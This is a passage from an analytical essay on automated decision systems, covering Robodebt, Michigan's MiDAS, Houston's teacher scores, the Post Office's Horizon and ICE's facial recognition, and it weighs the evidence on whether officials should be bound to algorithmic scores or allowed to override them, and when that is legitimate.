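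A royal commission under Catherine Holmes heard from 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). In a sealed chapter, it referred several people for civil or criminal action. The commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. It also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

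Evidence from the commission reopened the question of compensation. On 23 June 2026, Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, on top of the A$112 million from the first. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of the new settlement, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include the withdrawn debts, since the debts and the two settlements add up to about A$2.42 billion. In September 2026, the government said it would exempt the payments from tax and expected people to receive them before the end of the year, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

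### Michigan's fraud findings

Robodebt's averages produced false debts, but in Michigan most of the people falsely accused of fraud had been overpaid.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a $47 million system called MiDAS to identify claimants who had committed fraud, and in many cases the software made the finding with no investigator involved. A fraud finding brought a penalty as well as a demand for the money. The agency later reviewed every case from the period in which it had imposed a penalty and the claimant had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

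| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Together that is about 70% of 62,784 cases. People often quote a higher figure, 93%, from a first review of 22,427 cases that the agency finished in 2016. A third figure, 92%, comes from appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. People who know they have a good case are more likely to appeal, so that number probably overstates how often the system was wrong. The 85% is the best of the three for judging what the software did when it decided alone, although it leaves out the people who appealed.

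In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count from that May, in which only 5% of reversals involved no overpayment at all. So the system may have been reasonably good at spotting overpayments but, as in Ruth's band, most of them weren't fraud.

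Other reversals look much more like Robodebt. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that some claimants hadn't earned those wages in the weeks when they claimed benefits. A quarterly total, like an annual one, can't show whether somebody worked in a particular week.

In principle the agency had to prove intent, but in practice a finding stood unless the claimant contested it in time, and many never got a fair chance to. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to people it accused, so they couldn't file timely appeals. By the agency's own count, appeals resolved 4,955 of the period's fraud cases, while claimants didn't appeal in 62,784, so only about 7% of cases went through a hearing. If 85% of the findings made by software alone were wrong, the low number of appeals doesn't show that people accepted them.

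Journalists pressed for a full review, as did Sander Levin, a member of Congress, who said that running a fully automated system in this way had violated federal law. The agency eventually refunded more than $20.8 million. Claimants also sued for damages in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek money from the state for depriving them of property without due process, and the state then agreed to settle.

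### Houston's teachers

Nobody has established how many of Houston's teacher scores were wrong, and that was roughly the teachers' complaint.

In 2011, the city's school district licensed a system called EVAAS from the software company SAS. According to Courthouse News, its "value-added" score estimated how much a teacher had contributed to her students' test results by comparing them with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The scores made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations from 2011–12 to 2015–16. Midpage, a service that summarises court cases, reports that the district changed its policies so that it could dismiss teachers whose students showed too little growth on this measure, and set goals for removing teachers it rated ineffective.

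A comparison of this kind is hard for a teacher to check using only her own students' results. In a much simplified example, her students gain 8 points over the year and the reported state average is 10, so she scores below average. If the true average is 7 and a processing error raised it to 10, she was above average. She couldn't find the error by checking her students' tests, because it is in the state figure. The district gave teachers summary reports and lists of the students linked to them, but not the algorithm or the full comparative data. According to Education Week (2017), the district couldn't verify the scores either, because the vendor kept its method secret.

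The teachers' union sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (Smith, 2017), federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith considered whether a public employer could dismiss teachers on the basis of a private company's secret algorithm. He had no inherent objection to the aim of quantifying performance, but the Fourteenth Amendment protects people against the state taking their property unfairly or by mistake, and teachers had a property interest in their jobs. The district asked him to rule in its favour without a trial. He denied that request for the claim that teachers lacked enough information to challenge their scores, finding that the system posed a "realistic threat" to their protected interests (quoted in Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein Beardsley reviews the court decision slamming VAM*).

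The court let a claim go to trial but did not find that any score was wrong or that value-added models are unsound. It rejected the teachers' broader arguments about irrationality and equal protection. An employer could therefore have a rational reason to use a rough measure and still owe the people it dismisses a way to check it.

The parties settled that October, before the claim went to trial. The AFT, a national teachers' union, says the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with staff to advise on evaluations, and pay $237,000 in legal fees.

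### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The UK Post Office used software called Horizon to keep its branches' accounts. When the software showed more money than a branch had, the Post Office treated the difference as a real shortfall and often prosecuted the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

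Suppose Horizon shows that a branch should hold £12,000 and the subpostmaster counts £9,000. Either £3,000 has gone missing or the software has recorded something incorrectly, for example by entering one transaction twice. Nobody can tell which happened from the £12,000 figure, because its accuracy is in dispute. Somebody would have to trace the individual transactions, but the subpostmaster didn't control the system that held them.

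English law made it harder to challenge a computer's output. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required prosecutors who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed it, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant can rebut the presumption, and Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that in principle this doesn't take much. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the evidence is reliable. But an article in Computer Weekly recounts that subpostmasters had to explain to a jury what was wrong with Horizon when they could only point to the shortfalls.

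Computers usually work, as the presumption assumes, but even a low error rate can matter a great deal when prosecutors select cases by looking for shortfalls. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 branches, if the software creates a false shortfall in 1% of branches and 0.2% of subpostmasters steal, then 100 branches have a false shortfall and 20 have a real one. About 83% of the people the Post Office would suspect are innocent, even though the accounts are right in 99% of branches.

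Computer Weekly first published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. A court properly examined the software only a decade later, after a large group of subpostmasters sued. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused the shortfalls, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). The Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop the subpostmasters from proving this, according to *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (Computer Weekly).

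Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence about the presumption in January 2025. A year later, members of the House of Lords proposed bringing back section 69, and then a milder version that would let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the milder amendment on 10 March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). After meeting the minister, Lord Arbuthnot, who supported the amendment, expected her to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. He pointed out that German systems have to pass formal tests before a court can rely on their output, and that France also requires proof that digital evidence is reliable.

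The presumption survived, a result Lord Arbuthnot called an absurdity. Baroness Kidron asked how a person affected by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. New rules could give defendants that access while formally keeping the presumption, so whether they work will depend on details the government had not yet settled. In the same debate, Lord Beamish said that the first case involving Capture, an older Post Office system that ran on floppy disks, was on its way to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it.

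### Mobile Fortify: definitive or advisory?

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to identify people. An officer photographs a face or scans fingerprints, and Customs and Border Protection compares them with government records. The app returns possible matches with biographical information, including whether the person has a removal order. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports that, according to officials, officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. Officials also said that it led to fewer detentions of people with legal status.

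The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees both agencies, says the results are advisory. La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes* quotes the department's statement that officers do not use them as the sole or main basis for enforcement. Officers must confirm a match through established procedures and additional information, and they remain responsible for judging whether it is correct.

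Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* describes a report by three advocacy groups, Mijente, Just Futures Law and Surveillance Resistance Lab. The report claims that ICE officials have treated a biometric match as a definitive finding of citizenship status, and that officers could disregard a birth certificate if the app indicated otherwise.

If the groups are right, officers' treatment of matches showed the first of the four signs of obedience, since contrary evidence didn't change the result. The DHS statement doesn't refute them, because officers can treat a formally advisory result as final. But the groups oppose the programme and are reporting on other people's conduct, and their claim isn't an official finding. To settle the matter, DHS would need to publish how often officers released people whose documents contradicted a match, and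 how often they didn't.

Officers started using the app before the safeguards that might have produced such evidence were complete. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* points out that the department's public inventory of its AI systems still listed the impact assessment, independent review, ongoing monitoring and appeal process as in progress after that use began. People can't decline when officers scan them in the street, and the government may keep their photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that the app has made mistakes and that officers have used it on citizens.

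Searching a very large database makes false matches more likely. Suppose the software wrongly matched photographs of two different people only once in 100 million comparisons. If an officer scanned someone who wasn't in a database of 250 million pictures, the search would still return 2.5 false matches on average. The app's real error rate could be higher or lower than this invented one, but an error rate for comparing two photographs greatly understates the risk of a false match in a search of millions.

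A planned version of the app for local police would give officers even less information to weigh. It would search more than 250 million records, and the officer would get a text message with either an instruction not to detain the person under ICE's authority or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The code wouldn't be an order to arrest, since the officer would still have to ask ICE for the details. But the officer wouldn't see the competing photographs or how close the match was.

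Police have had the same problem with face matching in ordinary criminal cases. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in Kentucky after a match wrongly linked him to cheque fraud in 2024. In his lawsuit, he points out that the police department's own policy allowed officers to use matches only as investigative leads. In November 2026, a federal judge let the suit go ahead, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Vizcay Osorio alleges, but has not proved, that the detective relied on the match alone. The ruling concerns a criminal arrest, so it doesn't settle what an immigration officer may do with a match.

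### Wrong numbers and wrong procedures

| Case | What the output was | What followed | What the person had to do | How the problem surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | An average of annual income | A debt notice | Show what she had earned in each fortnight | Tribunal appeals, court cases, a royal commission |
| MiDAS | A finding of fraud | A penalty and repayment | Appeal in time, often without proper notice | Appeals, a state audit, journalists, the agency's own review |
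| Houston | An estimate of a teacher's effect on test results | A poor evaluation, possibly dismissal | Challenge a calculation she couldn't see | A lawsuit, which didn't establish an error rate |
| Horizon | A branch's account balance | Prosecution | Raise doubts about software she didn't control | Journalists, a group lawsuit |
| Mobile Fortify | A possible identity match | A stop, possibly detention | Disputed: perhaps nothing, perhaps overcome the match | Journalists and advocacy groups, with no official finding yet |

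Better calculations would have prevented some of this harm. If the Australian government had used people's actual fortnightly earnings, the woman in the example would have had no debt. Software without bugs would have produced no false shortfalls. In Michigan, though, even a perfect record of overpayments would not have prevented most of the false accusations, because such a record contains no evidence of what a claimant intended.

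Changing the procedure would have helped even with the same faulty outputs. An Australian caseworker could have used the average to choose which files to open, then obtained payslips before raising a debt. Michigan's agency could have required evidence of intent and made sure its letters reached people. Prosecutors could have been required to produce Horizon's transaction records and show that they were sound. These steps cost money, and automated systems are appealing partly because they avoid that cost. But the steps don't require anyone to know in advance which calculation is wrong.

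Human review and appeals also have to be able to correct errors. Michigan's investigators looked at 22,589 cases, but the agency later reversed 44% of the findings. Australian tribunals decided people's cases correctly but didn't stop the government from repeating the mistake. In Houston, a hearing would have been of limited use to a teacher who couldn't see the comparison her score depended on.

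These cases don't show how often automated decisions go wrong, because they are well known for having failed badly. Ten such scandals among 100 systems would be much more alarming than ten among 100,000, and nobody has a reliable count of the systems in use. Relying on well-known cases can also understate the problem, since smaller failures may go unnoticed. Hundreds of thousands of people received Robodebt notices, and subpostmasters could find one another and sue together. A score that disadvantages 40 people a year in one county might never lead to news coverage or a class action.

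Scandals also can't show whether people would have decided better. In Michigan, 85% of findings were reversed when software decided alone and 44% when an investigator was involved. These figures can't show how much the investigators contributed, because the agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer, and investigators may have received the ones where fraud was more likely to begin with. Administrative law judges also reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, including cases unrelated to the fraud review.

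## Are decisions better when officials must follow the score?

Since the 1920s, researchers have tested whether people or formulas predict better by giving both the same cases and waiting to see which was right. The formulas have nearly always done at least as well as the people. That record is the strongest argument for making officials follow a score.

### Meehl and the broken leg

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. He picked 21 factors, such as a man's age, his offence and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favourable for each man. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 who had fewer than five.

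Prison psychiatrists also predicted parole outcomes. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than Burgess's count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

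The psychologist Paul Meehl made such comparisons famous with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked a narrow question: if a person and a formula have the same information and there are only a few possible outcomes, which combines the information more accurately? In the roughly 20 studies he found, the formula won or tied. (Meehl scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.)

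A formula can still use what people notice. A 1941 scale used 30 ratings, including some vague clinical impressions, to predict how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. It correctly classified 85% of the 139 patients who did not improve, while psychiatrists correctly classified 49%. If Ruth's caseworker thinks Ruth's records look carefully kept, the agency could let the caseworker record that impression and use past cases to work out how much it should count.

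Extra information doesn't necessarily help the person making the prediction either. In a 1943 study, an equation predicted college students' grades from an aptitude test and their school record. Counsellors had both, plus personality tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

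Grove and Meehl describe a meta-analysis of 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the clinicians in 8. The other 64 were roughly ties. A clear win meant a gap about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula. Experience and training made little difference, and the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Of the 48 predictions in a later meta-analysis, which Recht cites, 52% favoured statistics, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured clinicians.

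Meehl also gave the best-known example of when to depart from a formula. Suppose an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should estimate a near-zero chance that he will go, even though the table doesn't include broken legs as a factor.

Meehl accepted that clinicians can spot such facts, but he wanted to measure how well they do it. When a clinician says a case is different, we can count how often she was right when she said so before. If the table did better in those earlier cases, people should ignore her, so in Meehl's words, "always the actuary will have the final word". The caseworker with the employer's documents faced the same test.

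A broken leg is an unusually good reason to depart from the score because it is rare, easy to verify, and everyone agrees that it makes a trip to the cinema unlikely. An official's impression that someone "sounded evasive on the phone" has none of these advantages. An official who treats every odd detail in a file as an equally good reason will override the score far too often.

Professionals sometimes reply that they use both the formula and their own judgment. Grove and Meehl think this avoids the question, because a professional still has to turn the facts in each file into one prediction. But she can do that by following the score in most files and departing from it in a few, and comparing her predictions with the formula's doesn't test that approach. The case for requiring officials to follow the score therefore also needs evidence about overrides.

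### Noise and knowledge

Recht argues that under Meehl's rules the formula wins almost by definition, because those rules judge predictions by their average score. Take all the claimants whose recorded data are the same, and let q be the share whom the agency has overpaid. If everyone in the group gets the same forecast p, the average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

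The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the error is smallest when p equals q. The best forecast is the group's own rate, and counting past cases is a good way to estimate it.

In Ruth's band q is 0.30, and a forecast of 0.30 for everyone has an average error of 0.21. Suppose a caseworker instead forecasts 0.10 for half the band and 0.50 for the other half, using hunches that have nothing to do with overpayment. Her forecasts still average 0.30, but her error rises to 0.25. Now suppose she has phoned people's employers, and the rates in the two halves really are 0.10 and 0.50. The same forecasts then have an error of 0.17. Someone watching her work would have to check the outcomes to tell whether her forecasts reflected real information about overpayment.

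Average error also doesn't capture the unfairness of noise. Two claimants with identical files can get different decisions because different caseworkers handled them. Officials' hunches may also depend systematically on traits such as a claimant's race. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* covers a 2024 paper by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. A binding score removes differences between officials' decisions. But if the score overstates the risk for some group, a binding rule also stops every official from correcting it.

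Recht thinks people should be careful about removing discretion, because officials often consider benefits that the evaluation leaves out, and because the people affected care more about their own case than about the average. He is right that a low average error doesn't show what is best for Ruth. But a caseworker's discretion doesn't help her if the caseworker's hunches are no better than chance.

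### Judging decisions when half the outcomes are missing

Courts never learn what detained defendants would have done if released. This problem, known as selective labels, makes it hard to test whether judges or formulas make better bail decisions. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail in New York in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* and dealt with the problem partly by using differences between lenient and strict judges.

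To illustrate the method, suppose that 1,000 defendants go by chance to lenient judges, who release 900, and 1,000 similar defendants go to strict judges, who release 800. The researchers start with the 900, whose outcomes they know, and have the algorithm pick the 100 riskiest to detain as well. They then compare misconduct among the remaining 800 with misconduct among the 800 whom the strict judges released. The algorithm never releases anybody whom the lenient judges detained, so the researchers don't have to guess what those people would have done. But this method can't test an algorithm that would release people whom even lenient judges detain.

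The study became influential evidence that an algorithm can substantially outperform judges. But like Meehl's comparisons, it tests judges against an algorithm and doesn't show what happens when a judge sees a score and sometimes rejects it.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied overrides more directly. Fifteen firms introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, starting at different times in different locations (131 in total, according to an early abstract). Managers learned whether each applicant was in the highest, middle or lowest group, but could still hire whom they wanted (NBER summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*). Workers hired with the help of the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer on average.

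Nobody knows how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who faced similar pools of applicants. For example, two managers might each have ten vacancies, ten applicants in the top group and ten in the middle group. One hires everyone in the top group, and the other hires seven of them and three from the middle. If the second manager knows something useful about those three, her hires should stay at least as long as the first manager's. But hires left sooner under managers who appeared to overrule the test more often.

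This comparison is valid only if the managers' situations are similar. At an unpleasant workplace, for example, top applicants might turn down offers and new staff might leave quickly, which would make the manager's choices look worse than they were. Length of stay is also an incomplete measure of a good hire, since a manager might reasonably prefer a more productive worker who will leave sooner.

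### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

The most detailed study of overrides is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A points-based tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

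A judge might override the tool only because she wants to release more people than it recommends. To account for differences in release rates, Angelova and colleagues compare misconduct among the defendants each judge released with misconduct among those the algorithm would have released if it had released the same share. Any remaining difference comes from which defendants the judge chose to release.

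The algorithm would release some people whom judges detained, so their outcomes are missing. Suppose it would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. Judges who release 80% of that group see misconduct among 12% of those they release, judges who release 90% see 14%, and judges who release 95% see 15%. Extending a straight line through these points gives an estimate of 16% if judges released the whole group. A judge who also releases 80% of all defendants but has a misconduct rate of 18% has done 2 points worse than the algorithm. Chance largely determines which judge gets which defendant, so differences between judges shouldn't come from differences in their cases.

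On this measure, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2025 with the same main findings.

These numbers depend on the extrapolation. Without any assumption about detained defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues tried several ways of extrapolating and got similar results. The extrapolation is also short, because many judges release nearly everybody in the lower-scoring groups.

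The skilled and less skilled judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used facts that the tool left out. To test this, the researchers built a model that imitated judges' release decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The skilled judges did better than the model, so something else they knew was helping them. The less skilled judges did worse, which suggests that the other things they considered were mostly noise.

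For instance, the less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants. In a survey about when to require money bail, they gave race and other demographic factors far more importance than the skilled judges did. The skilled judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

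### When people catch the model's mistakes

Workers who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline were given a tool that produced risk scores, but a glitch made some of the scores wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after they got it, but that they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score they saw was wrong.

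They could do this only by relying on something besides the displayed score. Under a binding rule, the county would have acted on every wrong score. The county could fix the glitch, as a supporter of binding scores might suggest, but only after somebody noticed it. The study's standard is what the score should have been, so it doesn't show whether the overrides kept children safer.

Grimon and Mills (2025) come closer to answering that in *Better Together?*, a field experiment that randomly varied whether child-protection teams could see a risk score. They report fewer injuries among children when the teams had the score, although the teams could disregard it. So an advisory score can help people. The experiment didn't include teams that had to follow the score, so it can't show whether requiring them to would have worked better or worse.

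*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, analyses a randomised trial in which a court received a pretrial risk assessment in some cases and not in others. Providing the assessment didn't significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and replacing the judge with the tool's recommendations would have made them worse. The trial allows a direct comparison of decisions made with and without the tool, but some of the outcomes needed to evaluate the tool alone are missing, so the researchers calculate a range of possible results for it.

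Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen employment caseworkers could see which training or job programme would probably help each person most. The caseworkers largely ignored these recommendations. A binding rule would have solved that problem, provided that the estimates were right.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools many experiments of this sort. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to help when the people were better than the system, and to hurt when they were worse. The caseworker who deferred to the model in half of their disagreements fits this pattern.

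### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it compares | What counts as a good decision |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Judges with an algorithm | Less misconduct before trial |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Managers who overrule a test often with those who rarely do | Workers who stay longer |
| Angelova and colleagues | Judges who see a score with the algorithm alone | Less misconduct at the same release rate |
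| Fogliato and colleagues | Responses to correct scores with responses to wrong ones | Rejecting the wrong scores |
| Grimon and Mills | Teams that see a score with teams that don't | Fewer injuries to children |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Judges with a score, judges without one, and the score alone | Cash bail only for people who would otherwise commit misconduct |

The evidence for binding officials to a score comes from estimates of what the results would have been if they had always followed a formula. None of these studies measured results under an actual binding rule.

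The studies also differ in how much information officials have beyond what the model uses. Hotline workers deal with reports about a particular child, and those reports can contradict a score. The bail judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing of less than five minutes, and much of that report repeated facts the tool had already counted. Extra facts must also be predictive to improve decisions. Managers may know a lot about applicants that isn't in their test results, but the hiring study suggests that they used it badly.

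Angelova and colleagues cite medical studies on both sides. One found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were not justified by measurable differences in how patients responded. Another found that doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medication less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

How a study defines success can determine its result. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it was fair to evaluate them on that. Caseworkers and sentencing judges have other legitimate aims. If a caseworker keeps paying a family with a newborn despite a score of 0.85, a study of overpayments will probably count the decision as a mistake, even if the agency would approve of it.

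The results also depend on how a study treats thresholds. Angelova and colleagues effectively let the algorithm use each judge's own release rate, so their comparison doesn't penalize it for a badly chosen cut-off. A court that binds its judges to the tool's actual recommendations adopts its cut-off as well as its ranking. If the cut-off is too strict, the court could make worse decisions than its judges would have, even if the tool ranks defendants better than they do. This may partly explain why the algorithm does well in one bail study and badly in the other.

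A policy's effect also depends on which overrides it prevents. The elected judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* jailed more people just before a vote without becoming much better at choosing whom to jail. A court that aimed only for fewer overrides could also end up jailing more people without choosing much better.

Finally, a policy that is right for the average official may be wrong for the best ones. If overrides raised misconduct by 3 percentage points for nine of ten judges with equal caseloads and lowered it by 3 for the tenth, the average effect would be an increase of 2.4 points, as in the bail study. Binding only the nine to the score would reduce misconduct by 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 for binding all ten.

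To get the extra 0.3, the court has to know which judge is the tenth. With about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many skilled judges there were, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify them. Years on the bench, demographics and political affiliation didn't help much. The one notable difference was that the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but a court could hardly grant discretion on that basis alone. It might be more practical to train judges, for example to consider what a defendant can afford before they set money bail.

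### What a more accurate model would change

Most of this evidence comes from tools much simpler than the models available in 2026. Better models strengthen the argument from accuracy, and they can make overrides harmful even if officials spot mistakes as well as they did before.

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 files wrong. A caseworker who reviews them catches 30% of its mistakes, but also wrongly overrides 4% of the files it got right. She fixes 60 files and spoils 32, for a net gain of 28. A new model gets only 50 files wrong. At the same rates, she now fixes 15 and spoils 38, so letting her override the model results in 23 fewer correct decisions. To break even, she would have to catch 76% of the new model's mistakes. That is possible, because those mistakes might be easy for a person to see, but the agency would need evidence of it.

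A more sophisticated method may not improve accuracy much if it uses the same facts. In the mid-Atlantic city, the points-based scores predicted misconduct about as well as a modern machine-learning method. New kinds of data could make more difference. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records, which makes far more information machine-readable than in Meehl's time. If a model could process the letter from Ruth's bakery, her caseworker would no longer be the only source of that information. Some broken legs would remain, because nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter.

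More capable models don't automatically make better decisions either. Ben-Michael and colleagues also replaced the judge's decisions with a large language model's, and the results were again worse than the judge's. Language models have improved since then, so the test needs repeating, and the earlier result is limited evidence of what a new test would find.

Other arguments for binding officials to the score, such as consistency, don't depend on accuracy. A rule that suspended everyone with an even-numbered claim would treat identical files more consistently than any group of caseworkers, but it would be absurd. Consistency is a reason to have some rule, and a better model doesn't strengthen that reason or establish that the agency is predicting the right thing or that its action helps.

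An accurate model can also become less accurate. Recht notes that medical risk scores stop working well within a few years, but institutions may leave them unchanged for decades. He also warns that professionals lose expertise when they defer too much to such tools, which would leave fewer people able to notice that a score has become less accurate.

Requiring officials to follow a score can also hide evidence that it has become less accurate. The bail researchers could estimate what high-risk defendants would do because judges had released many of them despite advice to detain them. If every judge had to follow that advice, nobody with a score of 6 would be released, and the court could no longer check whether the score was still accurate for that group.

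## When may an institution legitimately bind itself to a score?

Even if the agency could prove that its caseworkers make fewer mistakes when they must follow the score than when they may depart from it, Ruth could still ask what entitles the agency to decide about her this way. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) illustrates why with the example of a man who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. His friend invests well, cares about him and would manage his money better than he does, but none of this entitles her to manage it.

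Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, we can ask who may hold a power, how the holder must use it, and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how an institution uses its power, so they can't show that it should have that power, which is the question of legitimacy.

A benefits agency already has a legal power to decide claims, and Stone and Mittelstadt don't think it needs new permission whenever it buys software. It may need new permission if the software changes who holds the power or what the power is. One of their examples is COMPAS, a risk tool that many US courts use. It gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over detention that had belonged to the state. If Ruth's agency binds its caseworkers to a vendor's score, the people who chose the inputs and the threshold gain a power that the law may have given to caseworkers. A court struck down the Polish job centres'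 profiling on a similar point, because parliament hadn't chosen the data.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider several possible sources of authority. Consent requires that people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative, so it can't justify a score on which Ruth's rent depends. It also fails most often for poor people, who have the fewest alternatives. Public reason, an idea from John Rawls, requires a justification that no reasonable person would reject. It may settle whether citizens should have equal political rights, but reasonable people disagree about how many wrongful detentions are acceptable to prevent a crime. They think the most promising source is democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over how others may govern them. They acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee good results. A parliament could vote for a cruel threshold, so a public agency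 needs both the authority to use a score and a defensible way of using it.

### Being entitled and seeming entitled

Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish normative legitimacy, which an institution has when it meets the conditions for holding power, from descriptive legitimacy, which it has when people believe it meets them. They point out that Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came out. They expect people to misjudge automated systems especially often, because these systems become part of daily life, look objective and are often secret.

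*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys in which people rated the legitimacy of firms' decisions from short descriptions. Notices and impact statements, which scholars often recommend, didn't generally make the decisions seem more legitimate. Offering an appeal did when the outcome was bad. But neither an appeal nor a good outcome could make up for using race or the day of the week to decide.

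Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, showed each respondent 30 descriptions of government decisions, on subjects from repairing potholes to granting parole. Respondents considered algorithmic decisions more legitimate when a human was involved, even when the decisions were likely to produce significant errors. They also judged a mistake more harshly when a human made it than when an algorithm did.

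The finding about human involvement is worrying because it suggests that an agency could win acceptance by hiring somebody to sign whatever the software recommends. The Polish clerks who almost never overrode their software would have counted as humans in the loop. Still, people's beliefs matter for more than public relations. Objecting to a decision that depends on the day of the week is good moral reasoning, and public pressure can make institutions change. Martin and Waldman say they are measuring perceptions, not defending the use of these systems.

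### Rules that nobody debated

The reasons for following a rule depend partly on where it came from. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of automation:

- **Automating a written rule.** People have already made the rule, and software applies it. If the law refers to "regular income" without defining it, a programmer may have to decide whether Ruth's wages count, and so ends up making policy.
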